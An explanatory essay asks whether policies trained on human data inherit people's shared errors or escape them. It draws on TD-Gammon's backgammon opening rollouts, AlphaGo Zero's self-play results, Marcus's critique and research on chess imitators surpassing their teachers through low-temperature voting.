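# How to tell whether a learned policy inherited human blind spots or escaped them

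## Human blind spots and two ways to train a policy

Many machine-learning systems learn a task from records of people doing it. A chess program can learn from grandmasters' games, and a language model learns from human-written text. Such a system learns a policy, a rule that picks an action or answer in each situation. The policy may inherit mistakes that nearly all people make along with their skill, or it may end up better than the people it learned from. These outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside, because a program that disagrees with experts may be wrong or may have found something they missed, and agreement may come from shared knowledge or a shared error.

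Backgammon is an early and well-documented case. Two players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, and the first to take every checker off the board wins. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. A win before the loser has taken off any checkers is called a gammon and counts double. Players measure a position by its equity, the average number of points it yields per game.

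### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Looking many moves ahead helped chess programs a great deal, but it works badly in backgammon. With 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, every turn multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. A backgammon program needs to judge positions well instead, and Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, tried two ways to achieve this.

Neurogammon learned by adjusting a neural network until its choices came close to those of expert players. This is a human start, meaning training that begins by imitating human examples, whatever training comes later. Imitation was enough for Neurogammon to finish the First Computer Olympiad in London with five wins and no losses, making it the first learning program to win a tournament (Tesauro 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*).

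Training from scratch, also called tabula rasa, starts from random behaviour and uses no human examples. TD-Gammon was trained this way, as was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. TD-Gammon's network chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. This is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions.

The "TD" stands for temporal difference. After each move t the network gives an estimate Y(t) of how the game will end. If the estimate changes after the next move, the earlier one was probably off, and the training rule shifts the network's weights w to narrow the gap:

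w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here α sets the size of the step, ∇Y(k) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at move k, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Learning this way looked unlikely to work because random play is so bad that the first games often ran to several hundred or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game.

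Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* compared self-play with imitation of experts, using backgammon networks that received the same bare description of the board. The imitation networks learned from a database of more than 15,000 positions with expert choices. Both kinds were tested against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human experts would beat about 75% of the time. The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, and the best imitation network won 59.4%. When these two networks played each other over 10,000 games, the self-play network won 55%.

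This is nearly a comparison of two training runs that differ only in their use of human data, but the strongest self-play network also had far more experience, having learned from 200,000 games. The self-play networks raced and fought, while the imitation networks built blockades, as experts do. This often led to mutual blockades that the imitation networks could not evaluate properly. Tesauro suggested that a learner that copies an expert may get into situations it cannot handle.

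Tesauro then added some human knowledge to the self-play networks by giving them Neurogammon's hand-crafted features, extra inputs that encode concepts experts use. The score against Gammontool rose to 73%. Every version from TD-Gammon 1.0 onwards has these features, so the famous program used some human ideas even though it didn't learn from human games. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that by then the program surpassed even the best human players when it also looked a few moves ahead.

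### The opening slot

For about thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which players call slotting. The 5 point is among the most valuable on the board, and a second checker there on the next turn would secure it. Until then, the opponent can hit the lone checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, according to Keith's *Backgammon Openings* (2006), and a hit sends it back 20 spaces. The alternative is to split the back men by moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point, which is much less risky. TD-Gammon rated the split higher.

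A program's preference doesn't by itself show that a move is better, so players tested this one with a rollout. In a rollout, a computer plays out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, and the move with the better average result is judged better. Robertie's 1992 article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* included such a rollout, and the split had the better average. A few top players tried it, had some notable tournament successes, and won others over. By the time of Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), the split was the near-universal choice and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments. The change was less complete online. In Keith's sample of online games from 1994 to 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts, about a fifth of those who rolled 4-1 still slotted.

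A rollout is a kind of verifier, a test of correctness that does not rely on human opinion. The simplest example of a verifier is the result of a game. Rollouts are imperfect because a program makes all the moves, and if it handles one type of position badly, moves that lead there will look worse than they are. In Robertie's article, the program being tested also played the rollouts. Tesauro's answer to this concern was that experts had done years of rollouts with a weaker commercial program and found the results trustworthy for most ordinary positions. The tournament successes are separate evidence, but they are weak evidence of a difference this small because there were only a handful of events and dice partly decided them.

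How small it is became clear when stronger programs repeated the comparison. Keith used GNU Backgammon at its highest level and obtained these equities, in points per game:

| Opening roll | Slot | Split | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

If these figures hold, the experts were wrong to give up slotting with 2-1, and Keith reports that most of them had gone back to it. Even the 4-1 result may not last, since the gap had been shrinking as programs improved. The better play with 4-1 also depends on the match score. The slot wins slightly more games than the split but falls behind overall because it loses more gammons, so it is the better play when losing a gammon is no worse than an ordinary loss.

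Other corrections were much larger. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon played half of the roll the same way but used the other half to move two rear checkers up to the 17 point, whereas Sylvester had strengthened the blockade at the front. Experts would traditionally have rejected TD-Gammon's move because it gave up a defensive position they rated more highly. TD-Gammon's rollout put the gain from its move at nearly a tenth of a point, roughly ten times the margins in the table.

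A shared error is a mistake that most people, or most models, make in the same way on the same case, as when four strong players endorse the same inferior move. An individual error differs from one person to the next, as when a tired champion overlooks a threat late in a session. Individual errors tend to cancel when many judgements are averaged, but asking more experts does not correct a shared error. In 1984, Robertie polled sixteen experts on how to open with a 5-2, and all sixteen chose the same move. In Keith's rollout, a different move, unheard of before the 1990s, comes out ahead by 0.0055 points.

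The 5-2 opening was a blind spot, meaning a kind of situation in which a generally strong player or model errs systematically without noticing. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives a narrower, formal definition for programs that learn in a simulator. A simulated state is a blind spot if the program's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that the program cannot distinguish from that state. Their example is a driving program whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road it keeps driving when it should pull over, because its inputs are the same whether or not an ambulance is there. Backgammon experts could see the whole board, so their blind spots came from misjudging positions rather than from missing information.

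### Four outcomes

Crossing the human consensus with the model's choice gives four cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human consensus right** | Shared knowledge: experts and TD-Gammon both build points and hit exposed checkers | The model's own blind spot: TD-Gammon's weak technique in some endgames |
| **Human consensus wrong** | Escape: TD-Gammon's play of the 4-4 | Apparent inheritance: a program trained on experts' games that slots with 4-1, as they did |

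TD-Gammon fell into more than one of these cells, which a single verdict on the whole program would have hidden. Kit Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players, analysed dozens of its games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own. But he also found that in certain technical positions, such as when bringing checkers home past a point the opponent still held, a human could often calculate a better move.

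Which cell a move belongs in also depends on the verifier. On the evidence available in 1992, splitting with a 2-1 was an escape. On Keith's figures, the old experts had been right to slot, so TD-Gammon's preference for splitting was a tiny error of its own. By 1995 nearly all experts had adopted the split, so they and the program were making the same mistake. An observer that year who had the later rollouts would have classified it as apparent inheritance, even though the program's preference had not changed.

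### Quality, overlap and origin

Such cases raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model's choice is better than the human one (quality), whether the model makes errors on the same cases as we do (overlap), and whether human data caused that overlap (origin).

Disagreement with experts doesn't by itself show whether a policy has a blind spot or an insight. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a program that acts differently from a human demonstrator need not be wrong, since both actions may be acceptable. For an opening 3-2 in backgammon, the two most popular plays differ by one ten-thousandth of a point in Keith's rollout, so a program that makes one where an expert makes the other has shown neither insight nor a blind spot.

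Evidence that TD-Gammon played well does not show whether its remaining errors resembled human errors. The rollout of the 4-4 supports one move in one position. Testing for resemblance would require many positions where both TD-Gammon's and human players' mistakes are known. It would also require a correction for the mistakes that any two fallible players share by chance, which the error consistency measure provides.

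Mistakes shared by humans and a policy are weak evidence that the policy was trained on human data. The clearest example is the 2-1 split in 1995. Experts and the program agreed on the play, which later looked like an error, but the program had influenced the experts.

Human data can also cause an error that people do not share. If Tesauro's explanation is right, the imitation networks got into mutual blockades because they copied expert strategy and then misplayed positions that experts could handle. In that case, their errors would have matched the experts' errors poorly, even though human examples caused them. Human influence also does not necessarily make a policy worse. Neurogammon's features came from human concepts and made the self-play networks stronger, and a program with those features overturned the experts' judgement of the 4-4.

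Finding where a habit came from requires an experiment on the training itself, and Tesauro's comparison of the two kinds of network provides most of one. But its 55% result covers whole games, so it cannot trace any single habit to its source. To test the slot, one would give both networks an opening 4-1. If the network trained on expert choices slotted and the self-play network split, the expert examples would be the likely cause, although the difference in the amount of training could also matter. If both slotted, the cause would have to be something they shared, such as the design of the network or the difficulty of the position.

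## The case for training without human data

In Tesauro's comparison, the imitation networks lost to the self-play networks, perhaps because the expert examples held them back. Silver and Sutton (2025) present the most general version of this idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton developed the temporal-difference learning behind TD-Gammon. They argue that imitating people, on its own, is unlikely to produce superhuman ability on many important tasks, and that a system should learn mainly from experience, meaning data it generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

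Part of Silver and Sutton's argument is that human data is limited. They think AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system. Human data also lacks proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet. Both limits would exist even if human data contained no mistakes.

A model that learns to reproduce human reasoning may also learn its false assumptions. Silver and Sutton imagine that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago might explain it by God. More text from the same period would not correct these errors, because it would share them. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a model needs to do the same.

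A model can pick up human blind spots from human judgement even when it does not copy human examples. Developers often train language models by having people rate their answers, and a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. If raters undervalue a good strategy, the training discourages it. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake but that helped win the game. Raters who shared the commentators' opinion would have marked the move down.

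Silver and Sutton would replace such ratings with measurements of an action's consequences, which they call grounded rewards. A language tutor's reward could be its pupil's exam results, and a health assistant's could combine resting heart rate with hours of sleep. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only predict it. But somebody still has to decide which consequences count. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a user's goal, such as getting fitter, into a mixture of measurements and adjusts the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. A user who misjudges their own progress could therefore mislead the system.

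The essay does not ask developers to give up human data altogether. Its main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more radical aim of building a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe a system that learns everything from its own experience, starting with elementary motor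 skills. It will have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human text. Sutton has also founded a company, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Its goal is agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

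Go provides much better evidence for the approach than investors' confidence does. Silver's team removed human games from the training of a Go program that had depended on them.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1, first imitated human games and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play.

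Its neural network looks at a position and produces two outputs. One is a prior p, the probability the policy gives to each move before any search. The other is a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on promising moves, and arrives at a new set of probabilities π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the prior does. The program plays both sides according to π until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

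l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖², summed over all moves a

The first term grows as the network's prediction of the winner gets worse. The second is smallest when the prior matches the search probabilities, and the third penalizes large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting. A better network makes the next round of search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets. Search replaces the expert moves used as targets in imitation training.

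AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Within 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on games between human amateurs on the KGS Go server, mostly to see what self-play added. They used the same formula but replaced the search probabilities with the move the person had chosen. They tested both kinds of network on professional games as well. The last column shows a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days.

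| | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur moves predicted | 60.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting winners of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network's 60.4% accuracy was a record for predicting moves in Go. It also predicted moves better than AlphaGo Zero on professional games, where a direct comparison is possible. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting expert moves was therefore a poor guide to playing strength.

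It is less clear which network was better at predicting winners. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was, but the paper's table of errors shows a lower error for AlphaGo Zero. If the table is right, the human-trained network may have done worse because its training gave errors about the winner a weight of only 0.01.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. But its first choice matched the professional's in about half of all positions, even though it had never seen a human game. The version trained for 40 days, which also had a larger network, was much stronger, yet it matched professionals slightly more often. These percentages include both good and bad moves, so they do not show whether AlphaGo Zero and professionals made the same mistakes.

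### Corner sequences and ladders

Go players study joseki, established sequences of moves in a corner of the board. By tracking how often each one appeared in self-play, Silver and colleagues could see which joseki AlphaGo Zero found and which it later abandoned.

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. At 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often contained a weak move. At 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation more often. During the run it also found five standard human corner sequences (joseki), including the small avalanche.

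The joseki AlphaGo Zero rediscovered are good evidence that some human knowledge reflects the game itself and not just tradition. The new variation could be an escape from a human blind spot, but Silver and colleagues report no test of it against the old one. AlphaGo Zero's preference for the new variation doesn't show that it is better, since the program had also preferred the weak corner move at 10 hours.

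AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders surprisingly late in its training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and the group runs diagonally across the board to escape. A single stone far along its path can decide whether it gets away. A learner without human examples can evidently reach an advanced level in some parts of a game while it is still weak at something beginners know.

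### The match against AlphaGo Master

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. The strongest other program it faced was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master had first trained on human games and then by self-play.

In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero earned an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master one of 4,858. AlphaGo Lee was far behind on 3,739. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and on the usual scale the gap of 327 points gives AlphaGo Zero an expected share of

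1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87

or about 87% of games. In a separate match with two hours for each player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11. Chance alone would typically move the score of a 100-game match by three or four games, so the two results agree well, and AlphaGo Zero's advantage did not depend on fast play. (The formula printed in the paper uses e where the usual one has 10, and would predict only 69%. That cannot be the scale the researchers used, because they equate a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning.)

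AlphaGo Zero was clearly the better player. Whether it was better because it had avoided human games is harder to establish.

### Other differences between the programs

Comparing two training runs that differ only in their use of human data would answer the question directly. None of AlphaGo Zero's three main opponents differs from it only in that way.

The comparison with AlphaGo Lee is the least informative, despite the 100–0 score, because AlphaGo Lee had an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured how much the design mattered by training several designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network for both choosing moves and judging positions added around 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point advantage should win about 999 games in 1,000. If those gains carried over to the match, the new design could have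 produced a score close to 100–0 even if human games had done AlphaGo Lee no harm. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which announced the program, gave most of the credit to the new algorithm and said that human knowledge no longer limited the program, but the experiment suggests that the network design deserved more of the credit.

The human-trained network had the same design as AlphaGo Zero, which makes it a much better comparison. But it learned only by imitation, so it may have lost because its examples were human, because those humans were amateurs, or because it had no chance to learn from its own games. One could separate these explanations by continuing the network's training with AlphaGo Zero's self-play method and seeing whether it caught up. The experiment does show that three days of self-play produced a better player than three days of imitating amateurs, and that a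 program can become superhuman at Go without human examples.

In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, Satinder Singh, a computer scientist outside the project, responded to the result by saying that a system that learns to imitate people can at best imitate them, and will miss new insights in many complex situations. This may be true of a system that only imitates, but Master went on to learn from self-play.

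Of AlphaGo Zero's opponents, Master gives the most direct evidence about the effect of a human start. It used the same learning algorithm, search algorithm and general network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also had hand-made input features and used rollouts, which are fast simulated games that help to judge a position. Hand-made features had made Tesauro's self-play networks stronger, so Master's may not have been a handicap. The human start may have lowered Master's rating by more than 327 points if the features helped, or by less, or not at all, if they hurt.

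A smaller network or a shorter training run could also explain some or all of Master's deficit. Silver and colleagues used a network of 20 blocks for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and 40 blocks for its 40-day run, but they do not give the size of Master's network or how long it trained. Master played the match against the 40-block version.

Even so, Master's 60–0 record against professionals shows that starting from human data did not keep it at a human level. This fits Silver and Sutton's claim, which is about imitation alone. It counts against the stronger position Kahn attributes to Silver, that AI must discard human knowledge to reach superintelligence, at least in Go. Master could still have kept particular human errors while playing better than any person overall. To look for them, one could check whether Master went on playing human corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, and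 then test those sequences with a strong program unrelated to either.

### Human knowledge without human games

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that AlphaGo Zero was never a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the abilities of a person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

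AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and the procedure for searching ahead. They used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. They also chose a convolutional network, which can recognise the same local pattern anywhere on the board. DeepMind removed the rotations and reflections when it adapted the method to chess, which lacks those symmetries. Marcus counts such decisions as human knowledge entering the system, and notes that Fan Hui, who co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, was a European Go champion.

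Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. It was not given the rules of the games and did not use tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go without success and never reported the failure, but he offers no direct evidence.

Silver and colleagues had disclosed much of what Marcus lists. They name the rules, the scoring method, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge the program used, and claim only that it had no other knowledge of Go. They do not count tree search as knowledge of Go, since the same procedure works for other games. Still, search contributed a great deal. When AlphaGo Zero played the move its network ranked highest, without searching, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that played Fan Hui in 2015.

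Later work answered part of the objection. DeepMind's MuZero mastered many kinds of games without being told their rules, as Kahn notes, so a program can learn even these from experience. But its designers still built in the ability to search ahead. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises a more general reply, Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. Sutton holds that the largest advances have come from computing power and learning with little built-in knowledge, while researchers' attempts to add their own intuitions have been less successful in the long run. On this view, the remaining human contributions are conveniences that later systems may learn to do without. Marcus holds that learning depends on some built-in structure.

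Whether a policy inherits human blind spots depends more on the kind of human knowledge it is given than on the amount. The rules and symmetries of Go are facts, but human game records also reflect the players' opinions about which moves are good, which can be wrong. Marcus's objection therefore weakens the claim that AlphaGo Zero began with no human knowledge, but not the claim that it avoided copying human misjudgements.

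Convolution and tree search encode no judgment about particular moves, but they can make some positions easier to learn than others. Each convolutional filter in AlphaGo Zero covers a 3 × 3 patch, so information moves only one point across the board per layer, while a ladder can run from one side to the other. This may be part of the reason AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late, though Silver and colleagues do not explain the delay. A designer's choices could therefore give a program a blind spot that did not come from human examples.

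Marcus also doubts how far success in Go extends. Go has two players, exact rules, no hidden information and no dice, and every game ends with a clear result. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems of this kind did not carry over from simulations to open-ended problems, and that this is why the field turned to human data. They expect grounded rewards to overcome this limit, but point out that real-world trials take time. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, but a new drug still has to go through slow tests.

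Fast, reliable checking may not be enough either. Two programs that place stones at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. Random steps in a formal proof almost never prove anything interesting. A proof checker would reject nearly all of them, leaving an untrained system little to learn from, which is plausibly why AlphaProof started with 100,000 human proofs.

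## The case that imitation keeps only the errors people share

Some chess networks that learned only to predict the moves of weak players are stronger than any of those players, contrary to Singh's remark that a system trained to imitate people can at best imitate them. This may be because a network trained on many people blends their choices, so individual errors tend to cancel. If so, an imitator should keep only the errors people share.

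### Imitation as a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *Transcendence*. Suppose k experts all face the same situations x, and expert i chooses action y with probability f_i(y|x). A network that predicts their choices perfectly, without knowing who made which, learns their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x), summed over i = 1 to k

Each action earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move, and R(f) is the average reward of policy f. Zhang and colleagues speak of transcendence when the trained model earns more than the best of its experts:

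R(model) > max R(f_i)

A model that picks actions in proportion to the probabilities in f̄ cannot achieve this. It plays as if it drew an expert at random for each move and copied that expert's choice, so its reward is the experts' average, which is never higher than the best expert's:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

Singh's remark holds for a model used in this way. But developers can also set a temperature τ, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

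p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ), summed over all actions y′

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. (The formula in *Transcendence* differs slightly but has the same limit.) The most likely action in f̄ is the one with the most support among the experts, so a low temperature amounts to a plurality vote, in which the winner needs more support than any rival but not more than half. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely action would beat the best expert.

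Such a vote can be far more accurate than the voters. Suppose ten experts each know the best of 20 moves in a different tenth of all positions and choose at random in the rest. Each expert finds the best move 14.5% of the time. But in every position, the best move has an average probability of 14.5% across the experts and each other move has 4.5%, so the vote always picks the best move.

### The chess experiment

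Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the online chess server Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for the first network, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of each game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

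At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper puts the first nearer 1450. On the usual rating scale, a network rated 1450 would score about 93% against the best players in the training data capped at 1000. Neither network surpassed its teachers at a temperature of 1, and the network with a cap of 1500 did not do so even at low temperature.

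Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably well until a serious blunder at a key moment. If other players blunder in different positions, the vote avoids the mistake. The network still matched Stockfish's first choice in only 30% of positions, up from 23%.

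*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that each learned to predict the moves of players in one rating range. The network trained on players rated about 1100 also exceeded their rating, reaching 1487 in fast games on Lichess, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Part of that gap may exist because a program does not get tired or panic when time is short, rather than because of voting. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it compares the same network at different temperatures.

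They attribute the 1500 network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. As they had expected, the choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

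This is only weak support, because choices also become less varied when more players find the right move. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. A simpler explanation for why none of the three networks got much beyond 1500 is that a small network may not be able to play better than that without seeing the board. Training the same network on players rated 2000 would help to test this. If it still played at about 1500, the network itself would be the likely limit.

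### Two positions

Diversity helps only if the mistakes are spread thinly enough for the best move to come out ahead. Consider two invented chess positions. In position A, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% scatter evenly over six inferior moves, so each of those gets 10%. In position B, 30% find the best move and 70% make the same mistake. A model that has learned these percentages exactly will make errors at the following rates:

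| Temperature | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 97% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the two positions are equally common, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 cuts the overall error rate from 65% to 50%. The model plays better overall, but it never finds the best move in B, which three in ten players find. An imitator can therefore beat all its teachers and still have a blind spot that many of them lack.

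Collecting more votes does not help in B. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the corresponding result for repeated answers from a single model. With enough samples, a vote between a correct and an incorrect answer is almost certain to be right if the correct answer is likelier, and almost certain to be wrong if it is less likely. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who share training, methods or blind spots. Some situations may leave such voters less than 50% likely to be right, and in those a majority vote goes wrong however many of them take part. Even in easier situations, correlated votes carry less information. If γ is the correlation between voters, the result from n of them is only as stable as the result from

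n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

### Watching errors as the temperature falls

The two positions suggest a test for inherited blind spots, though it is an inference from the theory and Zhang and colleagues did not run it. In positions where a verifier can identify the best move, one would lower the temperature and record which errors become rarer and which become more common. Those that become rarer would be scattered errors, as in A, and those that become more common would be candidates for shared human mistakes, as in B.

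Errors in a model's most likely answers would only be candidates for errors people share, because those answers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to human error. One would have to check what people did in the same positions. Chess openings are suitable for this because thousands of people have faced the same ones.

Bahuguna (2026) ran a related experiment in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Two small language models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each, and Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote:

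| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The last row looks worse than it is because both models were usually wrong, so the vote often turned a small chance of a correct answer into none. But accuracy fell by as much as 47 points on some questions and rose by as much as 70 on others, and nearly all of this variation was lost in the averages. Bahuguna did not compare the models' mistakes with people's, so the experiment shows that voting can entrench errors but not that those errors were human.

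A vote can also discard a correct answer that the model sometimes gives. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. When the most common answer was wrong, the correct one still appeared among the 16 in 43% of cases. Polling several models won't necessarily fix this, since the models that erred in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

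Some evidence from chess suggests that imitators keep systematic weaknesses. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired a Maia network with an almost equally strong version of Leela, a chess program trained by self-play. When the two disagreed, a third network, which saw the position but not the proposed moves, decided which to follow. The pair scored 0.54 points per game against Stockfish, while Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. Choosing between them at random brought no such gain, so each network was evidently weaker in certain recognisable kinds of position. The experiment did not test whether most people also go wrong in the positions where Maia is weak.

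### Beyond voting

An imitator can also surpass its teachers without relying on a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of transcendence. The researchers tested each by inventing a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then training language models on text by simulated experts who knew only some of the facts.

| Kind | How the model surpasses the experts | What it requires | Result |
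|---|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Voting removes scattered errors | Uncorrelated errors | Over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Skill selection | The model follows whoever knows the topic | Experts who write mostly about what they know | Near-perfect accuracy from many experts who each knew 10%, or even 1%, of the facts |
| Skill generalization | The model combines facts from different experts | Shared structure, and examples of facts being combined | 34% accuracy, against 20% for simple guessing strategies |

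The denoising result depends on the simulated experts making independent errors, which Abreu and colleagues built into the simulation. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a vote cannot be relied on to remove these.

Selection can avoid this problem. Most people may be wrong about a point of law, but if lawyers write most of the text on the subject, a model will tend to learn the lawyers' answer. This does not require a low temperature. Suppose two experts are each always right on one half of the questions and always wrong on the other, and each writes 90% of the text on the half they know. A model that samples from the combined text is right 90% of the time, while each expert is right only half the time. The example does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumes that every expert contributes equally to every topic.

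But selection works only if at least one expert knows the right answer. All sixteen experts in Robertie's backgammon poll played an opening 5-2 the same way, so a model trained on their choices would have had no better move to copy.

Generalization can produce an answer that no expert had, even though people supplied every fact the model used. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model may be able to say where the book's author was born. Generalization was the hardest kind to achieve, though accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

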